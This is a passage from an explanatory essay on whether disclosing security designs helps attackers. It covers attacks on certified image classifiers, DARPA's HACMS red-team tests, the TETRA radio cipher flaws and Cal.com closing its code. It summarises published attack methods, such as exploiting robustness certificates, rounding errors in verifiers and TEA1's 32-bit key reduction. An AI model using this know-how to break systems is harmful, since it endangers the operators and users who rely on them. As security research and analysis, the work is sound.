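Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. No change smaller than 0.73 can change the smoothed classifier's output from "cat". At exactly 0.73, the worst possible network would label 43% of the copies "cat" and 43% "dog".

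Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them cautiously from 100,000 noisy copies, which left at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. If no label has a clear majority, the classifier abstains. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labeled 49% of the test pictures with a certificate at least that large. For a radius of 3, the best figure was 12%.

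### Skipping the region where no attack can work

The operator of the hypothetical drone issued certificates that ranked flights by how easy they were to disrupt. A classifier's certificates similarly rank pictures, but an attacker can also use them while searching for a change that fools the classifier. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) call their method of doing this the Certification Aware Attack in *Et Tu Certifications*.

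If a picture has a certificate of 0.6, no change smaller than 0.6 will change its label, so the attacker can skip all of those and make his first step slightly longer than 0.6. If the label is still the same, he gets a certificate for the new picture and steps just outside that one too.

An invented example shows both stages of the attack. Suppose the label changes at a distance of 1, which the attacker doesn't know.

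| Distance from the original | Label | Certificate there | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.60 | Forward 0.63 |
| 0.63 | Right | 0.25 | Forward 0.26 |
| 0.89 | Right | 0.08 | Forward 0.20, the smallest step he allows |
| 1.09 | Wrong | 0.06 | Back almost 0.06 |
| Just over 1.03 | Wrong | | |

In the last step, the attacker uses the certificate for the wrong label. It guarantees that every picture within 0.06 of the current one also has the wrong label, so he can move up to that distance back towards the original. This makes the change smaller and harder for a person or a program to notice.

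Cullen and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model, including its gradients and the noise level σ. They tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They compared it with four established attacks that ignore certificates: projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and, except on ImageNet, AutoAttack. PGD, which takes steps of a fixed size along the gradient, was usually the closest competitor. The results below are for σ = 0.5.

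| | Labels changed, new attack | Labels changed, PGD | Median change, new attack | Median change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

According to the abstract by Cullen and colleagues, the attack finds the smallest changes "74% more often than comparable attacks" and reduces the median change by more than 10%. The paper doesn't explain the 74% figure. The nearest measure in its results is the share of successfully attacked pictures on which the new attack made the smallest change of all the attacks. That share ranged from 63% to 97% across the three datasets and two noise levels in the results table, but the text gives 54% for the case listed there as 63%. The second claim is easier to trace to the results, where the median change was on average 11% smaller than the next best attack's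 on MNIST, 12% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 52% smaller on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figure probably makes the new attack look better than it is. Each median covers only the pictures on which that attack succeeded, and PGD succeeded on more of them, presumably including some that needed larger changes. The new attack's time saving is clearer. At the lower noise level, it took about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture, including the time to compute certificates, while PGD took 51 seconds.

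The advantage also shrank against classifiers trained with MACER, which aims for larger certificates. At the highest noise level, the new attack changed 59% of their labels, compared with 98% for PGD. But the new attack beat PGD on a small MNIST network whose certificates came from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. So the weakness isn't limited to randomised smoothing, although the team had not fully tuned either attack for that test.

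These experiments measure what an attacker gains by using certificates, which differs somewhat from what he gains when a defender publishes them. The attacker in the tests had the whole model and could compute every certificate himself. Someone with only the published radius of one picture would know how far to alter it but not in which direction, and would have no certificates for the altered pictures along the way.

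### Wrong answers with large certificates

A certificate guarantees that nearby pictures get the same label, but the label may be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every picture, so all its answers are certified even though most are wrong.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used this gap to make adversarial examples that receive convincing certificates. Their Shadow Attack pushes the picture far into the wrong class by searching for a change that gives the wrong label to as many of 400 noisy copies as possible, which makes p_A large and so makes the certificate large. Most attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so the result lies close to a boundary, where the certificate is small or missing.

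Such a change has to be large in ℓ2 distance, so Ghiasi and colleagues make it hard to notice. Their program subtracts three penalties from the attack's score, for changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, shift the overall colour, or affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting change looks like soft shading. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate.

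| Mean certified radius | Noise level σ | Ordinary pictures | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's text says that the attack pictures had larger average radii in general, but on ImageNet that held only at the lowest noise level. The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a defence that limits how far any single pixel may change. With a limit of 8/255 and the smaller networks, about 28% of ordinary pictures got the right label and a certificate, while about 33% of the attack pictures got a wrong label and a certificate. On the attack pictures, a user who gave certified answers extra trust would have done worse than one who ignored the certificates.

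Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether an attacker needs such large changes. Their attack, GhostCert, first finds the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier and matches them to the outlines of objects. It then changes only those parts and limits the total distance. Like the Certification Aware Attack, it requires full access to the model and its noise level.

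The researchers tested GhostCert on ImageNet against three defences, using 100 correctly classified pictures for each combination of model and noise level. One defence was an ordinary smoothed network, and another was a group of three networks with averaged outputs. At the lowest noise level, GhostCert fooled the group nearly every time, while Shadow Attack fooled it about 40% of the time. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded more than 80% of the time and Shadow Attack slightly more than 20%.

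The third defence, DensePure, removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, and Vo and colleagues found it the hardest to fool. GhostCert fooled it between 30% and 100% of the time, depending on how large a change it could make, and its certificates were about as large as Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. In a survey, participants chose GhostCert's picture as more natural than Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time.

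With the tightest limit and a noise level of 0.5, 84% of GhostCert's attempts to produce a chosen label failed but made the ordinary smoothed network abstain. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a system, such as a camera at a gate, from working.

Neither attack refutes the formula, and both papers acknowledge that the certificates are still correct. In one of GhostCert's examples, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The attack changed it by a distance of 4, and the altered picture got a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. The first certificate covered only changes smaller than 0.40. The second correctly guarantees that pictures within 1.23 of the altered one get the same wrong label, and the original is outside that range.

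Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate, which is a reason for the user to look more closely. A certificate is not evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the picture.

### When the verifier's arithmetic is wrong

A certificate can also be false because computers round numbers. A neural network performs millions of operations and rounds after each one, but many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact. The thief who robbed Balancer's pools also exploited rounding, in a price calculation.

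Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that either proves that a picture's label cannot change within a given range or returns a picture in that range with a different label. They darkened a test picture until MIPVerify could only just prove its label safe. They then used MIPVerify to find the picture in the permitted range that came closest to a different label, and made random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness scale to that picture until rounding errors changed its label. The altered picture was still inside the range that MIPVerify had declared safe.

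They tried this with 32 pictures from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a false guarantee, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. Every way of running the network produced at least eight false guarantees. A fast method with larger rounding errors produced the most, in 32 of 64 cases. A developer could therefore verify a network, switch to faster software and lose the guarantee without changing the network.

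Somebody had to choose the brightness of the darkened pictures with great care, but attackers can do the same. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports false guarantees for unaltered test pictures.

Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies the network. A company might accept outsiders' networks that pass a robustness check. The researchers built a network with a component that the verifier CROWN proved would never switch on, but in practice rounding errors switched it on and changed the label. CROWN was safer when the attacker couldn't alter the network. It is more conservative than MIPVerify and certified none of the darkened MNIST pictures.

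Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to cover the rounding error, such as verifying a range of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nobody has shown how large the error can get, and an attacker who designs the network can magnify it. Verifiers can instead round every intermediate result in the cautious direction, but the guarantee then holds only for particular software and hardware, which the certificate should name. Developers can also restrict the network to numbers so coarse that rounding errors disappear, though researchers know less about how to train such networks well.

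Keeping the certificates secret would not have prevented these attacks, because an attacker with the network and a copy of the verifier can generate the certificates himself.

### What to publish

Cullen and colleagues recommend that developers release only the label. Hiding the radius alone isn't enough, because anyone who knows p_A, p_B and σ can calculate it. Developers would have to hide the probabilities too, although users often want them as a measure of confidence. The attacker doesn't need the exact σ, since in some tests a guess 50% too high still produced smaller changes.

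Users would then be unable to tell a fragile answer from a stable one. A hospital, for example, could no longer send scans with small certified radii to a second doctor. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certificates for individual inputs are a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical, and a way to end the contest between defences and new attacks. That benefit is hard to claim for a certificate the user never sees. But a user who takes a large radius as proof of a correct answer may be safer without the certificate.

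Secrecy would not hinder attackers who have the model, because they can compute certificates within seconds, use them to choose step sizes, and check that a spoofed picture will get a large radius before they submit it. In that case, hiding the radius would keep it only from users. An attacker without the model could train an imitation on the labels that a service returns and compute certificates on that. Cullen and colleagues expect this to take much more effort, but they did not test it.

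A compromise is to publish only totals, such as the 49% of ImageNet pictures that one classifier labelled correctly with a radius of at least 0.5. Buyers could then compare products. An attacker would learn roughly how large a change he usually needs, but neither he nor the users would learn anything about a particular picture. An outsider who wanted to check the total would need access to the model or, in principle, a proof that doesn't reveal the model. Cullen and colleagues propose a similar compromise in their 2025 position paper. Only people with trusted access would get certificates, but the software that computes them would be open so that others could audit it.

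Tightening the bound means proving a radius closer to the true limit. For randomised smoothing, no formula can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change beyond that radius, some network with those probabilities would change its label. Any improvement therefore requires knowing more about the network. There may be room for it, since the Certification Aware Attack's median change on CIFAR-10 was 56% above the certified radius, and the true limit for those pictures lies somewhere between the two. A tighter certificate would let users rely on a larger safe region, but it would also help the attacker choose better steps, without changing the network's actual robustness.

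To force attackers to make larger changes, developers have to change the classifier, for instance by using more noise. More noise lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of ordinary pictures correctly with the noise level σ at 0.25, but only 44% with σ at 1.

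## DARPA's HACMS: attackers given everything

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and a full-sized helicopter, and professional attackers with complete knowledge of the designs tried to break in. The attackers had taken over both aircraft before the rebuild, but they failed to take over either one afterwards. In most of the earlier cases, by contrast, people who searched a released model, proof or program found a way to break something.

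### The rules of the test

The programme assumed that attackers knew the design process, the architecture and all the source code, but had no physical access to the vehicle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that remote attacks mattered most because one attacker could hit many vehicles at once over a wide area. To limit the work, the programme also assumed that the hardware functioned correctly.

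It is realistic to assume that attackers have full knowledge of military equipment. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* warns that hostile states are able and willing to steal the source code of the agency's most sensitive systems.

Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the quadcopter was open to all the researchers, while only Boeing's engineers could work on the company's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the helicopter.

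According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, the attackers, known as the Red Team, had full access to the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries (the compiled programs) for both aircraft. They also sat in on design meetings.

In the first test, the Red Team had six weeks with the original software. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. They broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. DARPA's online case study, *HACMS*, adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could break in.

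The first assessment also exposed a gap in the helicopter's specification. The specification followed a published NATO standard that lets any number of ground stations receive the aircraft's data, so enough stations could use up all of the aircraft's radio capacity.

### What the researchers proved about the quadcopter

To decide what to prove, the researchers started from public catalogues of known attacks and common software weaknesses. They rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a new language that doesn't let a programmer write certain memory errors. By the end of the first phase they had about 80,000 lines of such code, and had proved three properties:

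- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large family of attacks.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
- It eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches it.

The last property needs the words "that reaches it" because an attacker can always jam the radio. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore do the same without breaking any of these properties.

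### How seL4 confines a captured program

In the second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer for its radio and camera, like the helicopter's. Both mission computers ran seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel that does little more than control which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it and eleven more on a 480,000-line proof that it is correct.

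The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one describes what each operation does, the next describes how, the third is the C code, and the fourth is the compiled program. At each step, the developers proved that the more detailed version does only what the one above it allows. They also proved that the kernel enforces access rights. A program can't change data without permission or give itself new permissions, and it can't read another program's stored data unless the system's designers allowed it.

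These rights let designers divide a computer into partitions, groups of programs that can exchange data only through channels the designers have set up. On the quadcopter, one partition held the verified code for encryption and commands, and the other held the camera software and Linux, an ordinary operating system without such proofs. The camera software drew rectangles around objects of a chosen colour, and only the positions of these rectangles could pass from Linux to the rest of the aircraft.

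Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of the team that rebuilt both aircraft, describes a live demonstration in which attackers got into the camera software on two versions of the quadcopter over Wi-Fi. On an unverified version with a known flaw, they reached memory outside Linux, replaced the encryption keys with their own and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". On the verified version, they saw only blank memory where the keys should have been. They then overloaded Linux until it crashed. The operator lost the camera for a few seconds, but the aircraft flew on and landed safely.

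Unlike the invented drone, this quadcopter has a key, so Kerckhoffs's principle applies to it directly. The attackers knew everything except the key and still couldn't command the aircraft.

### Gaps that the attackers could read about

Like the Sancus model, the seL4 proof did not cover devices with direct memory access. A malicious driver could use such a device to overwrite the kernel, and an attacker might do the same from outside through a complex network card. Some processors have a component that prevents this, which the researchers formally specified but did not include in the verification. The proof also excluded physical effects such as row-hammer.

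The helicopter had further gaps in verification. Its mission computer used an Intel Core i7, and for 64-bit processors of that family the project's proof covered the second description of the kernel but not the C code. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" is therefore too strong for the helicopter. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, because seL4 did not support its processor. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

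Verified parts can also fail when they are combined. Ivory and another of the project's tools each generated a definition of the same block of data. Ivory's definition reserved 300 bytes for one field, while the other tool's reserved 67. When the program cleared the field, it wrote more than 200 extra zeros and crashed. Ivory is designed to prevent this kind of memory error, but its guarantee held only if all the definitions came from Ivory.

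### Results after each phase

The programme had three phases of 18 months, with a new assessment after each one.

| Assessment | Where the attackers started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | Outside both aircraft | Took control of both |
| After phase 1 | Outside the quadcopter | Could not get in |
| After phase 2 | Outside both aircraft, then inside the Linux partition | Could not get in from outside; destroyed the camera software but could not leave the partition |
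| After phase 3 | Outside, and in non-critical parts on board | Found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts |

The Red Team had six weeks in each of the first two phases. The second test was much harder for the defenders because the attackers had administrator rights in the Linux partition and could run any program there. They launched one attack from there while the quadcopter was flying. It wiped out the camera software but did not affect the flight controls.

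The Red Team called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack" in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. The team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

### The flight with pilots on board

DARPA also describes a trial in which the Red Team tried to hack the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. According to the case study, the researchers trusted the software enough to risk the pilots' lives.

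Rockwell Collins' less dramatic account of the final demonstration flight, on 9 February 2017, describes two attacks that the team had planned in advance. In one, a virus written by the Red Team entered through a USB device and tried to spread from the data recorder to the camera. seL4 confined it to the recorder's partition. In the other, Boeing altered the camera software to lead the helicopter out of its permitted area. A verified component that checked the helicopter's position made it hover before it reached the boundary.

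A safety pilot could override the rebuilt software at any time, which Rockwell Collins says kept the flight safe whatever the team changed on the mission computer. If DARPA means the same flight, it was a demonstration of two known attacks, not an open-ended attempt to break in. The six-week assessments are much better evidence than the flight.

### How much the result shows

Comparing the quadcopter before and after the rebuild exaggerates what the proofs achieved. The original had no security, and its radio messages were unencrypted. The rebuild added authentication, which would have stopped the simplest attacks even without a proof. At the end of the first phase, the new software also lacked some of the original's navigation functions, so attackers had a little less to target. The programme didn't include an unverified rebuild with the same design, which would have been a useful comparison.

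The tests also had no second team working without the documents, so they can't measure how much disclosure helped the attackers. But the attackers failed even with the documents, so a team of equal skill with less information would probably have done no better in the same six weeks.

A hostile state could spend much longer than six weeks, and a different team might have tried other attacks. The programme also told the attackers what to aim for and ruled out hardware attacks. Someone who only wanted to stop the quadcopter from receiving orders could have jammed its radio. Most of the published accounts come from people who managed the programme or built the software.

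Evidence from other verified software makes it less likely that the HACMS software withstood attack by luck. The two projects that persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS were seL4 and CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, found by feeding them random programs. The CompCert bugs were in a part without proofs and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time turned up no case in which the verified part translated a program wrongly. Fuzzing lean-zip had a similar outcome.

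HACMS therefore supports only the conclusion that disclosure does the defender little harm when attackers need to break a proved property and the proof's assumptions hold. To command the quadcopter by radio, an attacker without the key would have had to corrupt its memory or get it to accept a forged message, and the proofs ruled out both. Attackers of Sancus also needed to break a proved property, but the processor did not satisfy the proof's assumptions. The Balancer thief didn't need to break any property that Certora had proved.

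### What has happened since

seL4's developers released the kernel and its proofs in 2014, before the second-phase tests, so outsiders have had far longer than six weeks to search them. The quadcopter's software is also online. DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system "to this day" and that a challenge to hack the drone at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, failed too. It doesn't say how many people tried or for how long.

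seL4's proofs assume correct hardware, and that assumption has become harder to defend. In 2018 researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw in many Intel processors that could let one virtual machine read data belonging to another on the same chip. Such a leak could expose an encryption key held in another partition without contradicting the proofs. The proofs also don't cover leaks through timing, as Anna Lyons's discovery had shown in 2012.

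DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It calls these projects successes, but its case study doesn't describe attacks on them in the same detail. Cost is the main obstacle to copying HACMS. A newer programme, PROVERS, addresses this by developing tools to help engineers without specialist training design easily verified software, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when the software changes. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software as thoroughly as seL4, and recommend proving the critical parts and confining the rest.

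### Hiring attackers instead of publishing

A company can disclose a design to attackers without publishing it. Boeing's helicopter code was closed even to most HACMS researchers, but the Red Team could read all of it. Hired attackers who have the documents don't need to spend their six weeks working out how the system functions, and they report what they find to the developers first. After the baseline assessment, for example, the helicopter's designers added a component that authenticates messages from the ground.

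This gives a company some of the benefits of publication without handing the same files to criminals. But the company chooses the team, the time limit and the targets, and customers have to trust its account of the results. Anyone who doubts the quadcopter result can download the software and try to break it, but for the helicopter, outsiders have to rely on the Red Team's verdict as the developers quote it.

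## Keeping the design secret: TETRA radio and Cal.com

Boeing kept its helicopter code from the public but let a team of attackers read all of it. The designers of TETRA, a radio standard for police forces and infrastructure operators, kept its encryption algorithms secret for more than 25 years, and outsiders who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Cal.com, a scheduling company, closed its source code in April 2026 after five years as open source, because AI had made public code easy to search for vulnerabilities. The TETRA and Cal.com cases concern algorithms and source code, not proofs, so they are only weak evidence of what secrecy would do for a verification model.

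### Getting the algorithms out of a radio

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) in 1995. More than 100 countries use it, and it is the most common police radio system outside the United States. Railway, pipeline and electricity companies also use it to send commands to their equipment. Most of the standard is public, but ETSI withheld the algorithms that encrypt the radio signal, TEA1 to TEA4, and those that check identities and distribute keys. Manufacturers could get these algorithms only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement and built their radios to resist reverse engineering.

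TEA1 was for general use worldwide. ETSI reserved TEA2 for European emergency services and offered TEA3 to their counterparts elsewhere. Hardly anybody uses TEA4.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) point out in *All cops are broadcasting* that someone could get the algorithms by signing the agreement, stealing the documents or taking a radio apart. The three researchers, from the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, could not have published if they had signed, so they chose to take apart a Motorola radio that was on general sale.

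Amateur radio forums had copies of the radio's software, but the part containing the algorithms was encrypted. The processor decrypted it only inside a protected area that other programs could not read. The researchers used ordinary software flaws to take over the rest of the processor, then timed the protected area as it decrypted data. The timings depended slightly on the decryption key, so the researchers could work out the key after many measurements.

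Midnight Blue says it began the project in January 2021 and first reported to the Dutch national cybersecurity centre that December, so a small team recovered the algorithms and found serious flaws in less than a year. The researchers then spent a year and a half sharing remedies with the people affected before going public, according to *TETRA Radio For Critical Comms Is Vulnerable, Researchers Show* (2023), a notice from NLnet, the foundation that funded the work.

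### An 80-bit key that works like a 32-bit one

TEA1 takes an 80-bit (ten-byte) key, but before encrypting anything, it compresses the key to 32 bits (four bytes) and uses only those. A lock with a ten-digit code would have the same weakness if it reduced every code to a four-digit number and checked only that number. Of the ten billion possible codes, a million would open the lock, and a burglar would need at most 10,000 attempts to find one.

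For TEA1, the compression reduces the attacker's search by a factor of

2^80 / 2^32 = 2^48 ≈ 281 trillion

Meijer and colleagues tried all 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, in 52 seconds on one graphics card. The result lets an attacker read and forge messages on one radio channel. With results from three channels, they could also recover the full 80-bit key in seven minutes. That key works across the whole network. An attacker can read messages just by listening, which the operator can't detect. The method also works on old recordings.

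The table shows how long the same card would need for other key lengths if each guess took as long as it does for TEA1. TEA7 is a newer algorithm from 2022.

| Effective key length | Algorithms | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | TEA1 | 52 seconds |
| 56 bits | TEA4, TEA7 | 28 years, or ten days with 1,000 cards |
| 80 bits | TEA2, TEA3 | About 460 million years |

### Who knew about the short key

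Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) dates the algorithms to 1996 and 1997, so the weakness had existed for about 26 years when Midnight Blue announced it in July 2023. Many people already knew about it. Every manufacturer with the specification could see the compression step. Gert Roelofsen, a former member of ETSI's expert group, told a Dutch newspaper that the government had known for 30 years. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but they did not intend to publish it.

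Customers were the least likely to know how secure the system was. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that customers had to make sure a system was secure enough for them, but agreed that this was difficult with a private algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers could have told their customers.

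ETSI rejected the word "backdoor". Its statement, published in The Critical Communications Review as *ETSI & TCCA Provide Statement on TETRA Security Algorithms Research Findings Publication* (2023), attributes the strength of the encryption to export controls and recommends end-to-end encryption, a second layer between the two people talking, as a remedy for TEA1. Cees Jansen, one of the original developers, also disputes the word because anyone with the specification could see the compression. However, Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that a key that was openly 32 bits long would also have met the export rules. The rules therefore don't explain why the key looked longer than it was, though they can explain why the encryption was weak.

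Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. The researchers responded by running their search on a 1998 laptop with a 266 MHz processor, which found a key in 12.5 hours. Operators of networks that use one shared key are supposed to change it every few weeks, but Alich and colleagues report that many never do. An attacker in the late 1990s could therefore have found the key in half a day and listened for weeks.

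### What the secrecy bought

While the design was secret, an attacker who wanted to read TEA1 traffic first needed stolen documents, a helpful insider or specialists who could break into a protected processor. That probably kept out many criminals, though not intelligence agencies. But once someone has published the design, nobody has to repeat that work, and the leak to Bochum suggests that some people could skip it altogether.

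TEA1 also relied on secrecy for protection that its key should have provided. Anyone who knew how the algorithm worked could read its traffic within a minute. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, so its users lost little when the algorithm became public. The quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS programme likewise kept out attackers who knew everything except the key.

Nobody can say how often TEA1 was exploited. ETSI said in 2023 that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Midnight Blue had no hard evidence of any either, but points out that listening leaves no trace. A police force may never find out that someone has decrypted its radio traffic, whereas the payment-card thefts of 2010 and 2011 were discovered because money went missing.

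### What went unreviewed

The secrecy may have discouraged research even on the public parts of the standard. Meijer and colleagues say that someone could have found one of the most serious flaws, which affected all the ciphers, without the secret algorithms. A TETRA radio encrypts each message with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the network's time. The network broadcasts the time without authentication, so an attacker posing as a base station can turn a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old stream. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi exploited similar reuse. The researchers suspect that others had not looked for such a flaw in TETRA because so much of it was closed. Testing the attack also required a base station, which they had to modify before it would encrypt anything.

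Finding another flaw required knowing the algorithms. When a radio joins a network, each side contributes a random number. The algorithms turn the two numbers into partial keys and combine these in a way that makes equal partial keys cancel out. An attacker who can predict the radio's number can make the radio accept a session key of all zeros. The design therefore assumes that the radio's random numbers are unpredictable. None of TETRA's specifications mentioned this assumption, and the Motorola radio derived its numbers only from its clock. The researchers rated the flaw as low in severity, but a published list of assumptions would have revealed this kind of gap to both manufacturers and attackers.

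The flaws were harder to fix because they were found late. Manufacturers could issue updates for some of them, but nobody can strengthen TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios. An operator who wants to replace TEA1 has to update or replace every device, with no secure transition period. Midnight Blue published the algorithms in August 2023 but withheld its attack programs. It also delayed publishing one identity-encryption algorithm until December to give users more time.

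### ETSI opens the algorithms

In the July 2023 interview, Murgatroyd said that ETSI was also keeping the three replacement algorithms, TEA5 to TEA7, secret because governments had strongly recommended it. He conceded that ETSI could publish them if it wanted, and defended obscurity as "also a way of maintaining security". The cryptographer Matthew Green called the idea of secret encryption algorithms "crazy" in Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*.

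That October, ETSI (2023) announced that the committee had changed course and agreed unanimously to release all seven encryption algorithms and both sets of authentication algorithms. Its reason was that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a design is in wide use. The specifications came out in 2024, and anyone can now download ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025), a later edition of the document that covers the original four encryption algorithms.

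Alich and colleagues then carried out the first detailed public study of TEA3. Midnight Blue had noticed that a substitution table in the cipher, which should give a different output for every input, gives the same output for two inputs. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about this, and they told him it was not a weakness. Customers could not check that answer until the algorithm was public.

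The study also found that the part of TEA3 that processes the key splits into two smaller parts. As a result, it repeats after roughly 2^40 steps, while a better design could have run for 2^80. This would have allowed a shortcut for finding about 75% of keys if another input to the cipher, which changes with the network's time, had been at least 32 bits long. That input has 29 bits, and the researchers found no practical attack. After decades of use, TEA3's users have some independent evidence that it works, but also reasons to want a better cipher.

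The published documents contained errors. ETSI's specification calls the odd substitution table a permutation, which it isn't. Its description of how to prepare the time-dependent input is also clearly wrong, so Alich and colleagues relied on the code that Midnight Blue had taken from a radio. Like the errors in the libcrux specification, these did not affect the running code. Proving that a radio implements TEA1 exactly as specified wouldn't have exposed the short key, because the compression is part of the specification, and someone had to read the specification and object to it.

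### The recommended remedy was weak too

Two years after the first announcement, Midnight Blue examined the end-to-end encryption that ETSI had recommended to TEA1 users. These designs were also proprietary and covered by non-disclosure agreements. In a talk summary for the hacker camp WHY2025, the researchers say they obtained one of the designs from a Sepura radio after being scammed over a Motorola device.

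Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists six findings from about a year's work. The Sepura radio offered a version of AES, a respected public cipher, with its 128-bit key shortened to 56 bits. It's not clear who uses that version. By the table's rough measure, a well-funded attacker could try every 56-bit key in days. The weakness came from a layer that outsiders couldn't inspect, where someone had shortened the key, and not from AES itself.

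Some operators tried to phase out TEA1 by running it alongside TEA3. The researchers found that both ciphers use the same network key, so an attacker can recover the key through TEA1 and use it to read the TEA3 traffic. The risk ends only when the operator has switched off TEA1 completely and replaced all the keys. The researchers also found that ETSI's fix for the clock attack did not work.

According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, the key was apparently shortened for export reasons and nobody told customers clearly. Murgatroyd, who had by then left his post, replied that end-to-end encryption was not part of the ETSI standard and that suppliers and customers chose the key length together. Customers can hardly make that choice without knowing the effective length. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier on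 Security, 2025) that the weaknesses seemed deliberate.

### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com makes software for booking appointments. For five years anybody could read its code, run their own copy and suggest changes. On 14 April 2026, Pumfleet, one of the company's founders, announced in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that it would keep its production code private.

He argues that AI has made flaws easier to find. Finding one used to take a skilled person a lot of time, and people don't have the patience to examine everything. An AI system can scan a whole public codebase methodically, so publishing it is "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He cites a 27-year-old flaw in a BSD operating system, which AI found and turned into working attacks within hours. He also complains that different AI security products report different flaws, which leaves a company unsure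 when its code is safe. He admits that closing the code isn't a perfect solution and hopes to reopen it one day.

The claim that AI has made searching for flaws cheap is plausible. GPT-5, for example, checked smart contracts for about $1.22 each. The blog WhyOps reports that in January 2026 Gecko Security used an AI tool to find flaws in Cal.com's hosted service that allowed complete account takeover. This shows what a search can find, but Gecko was a security firm that published its findings, and WhyOps doesn't say how much Gecko relied on the public source code.

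The BSD example only partly supports Pumfleet's argument. The flaw survived 27 years of public access, which counts against the belief that open code gets enough review. But developers can repair a flaw once somebody reports it, and hiding the code would have left this one in place.

Cal.com kept some of its code open by releasing a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the code almost without restriction. According to daily.dev's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, a summary of an It's FOSS article, this version lacks business features such as team accounts and single sign-on, and Cal.com recommends it only for personal use.

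### Can AI read the program anyway?

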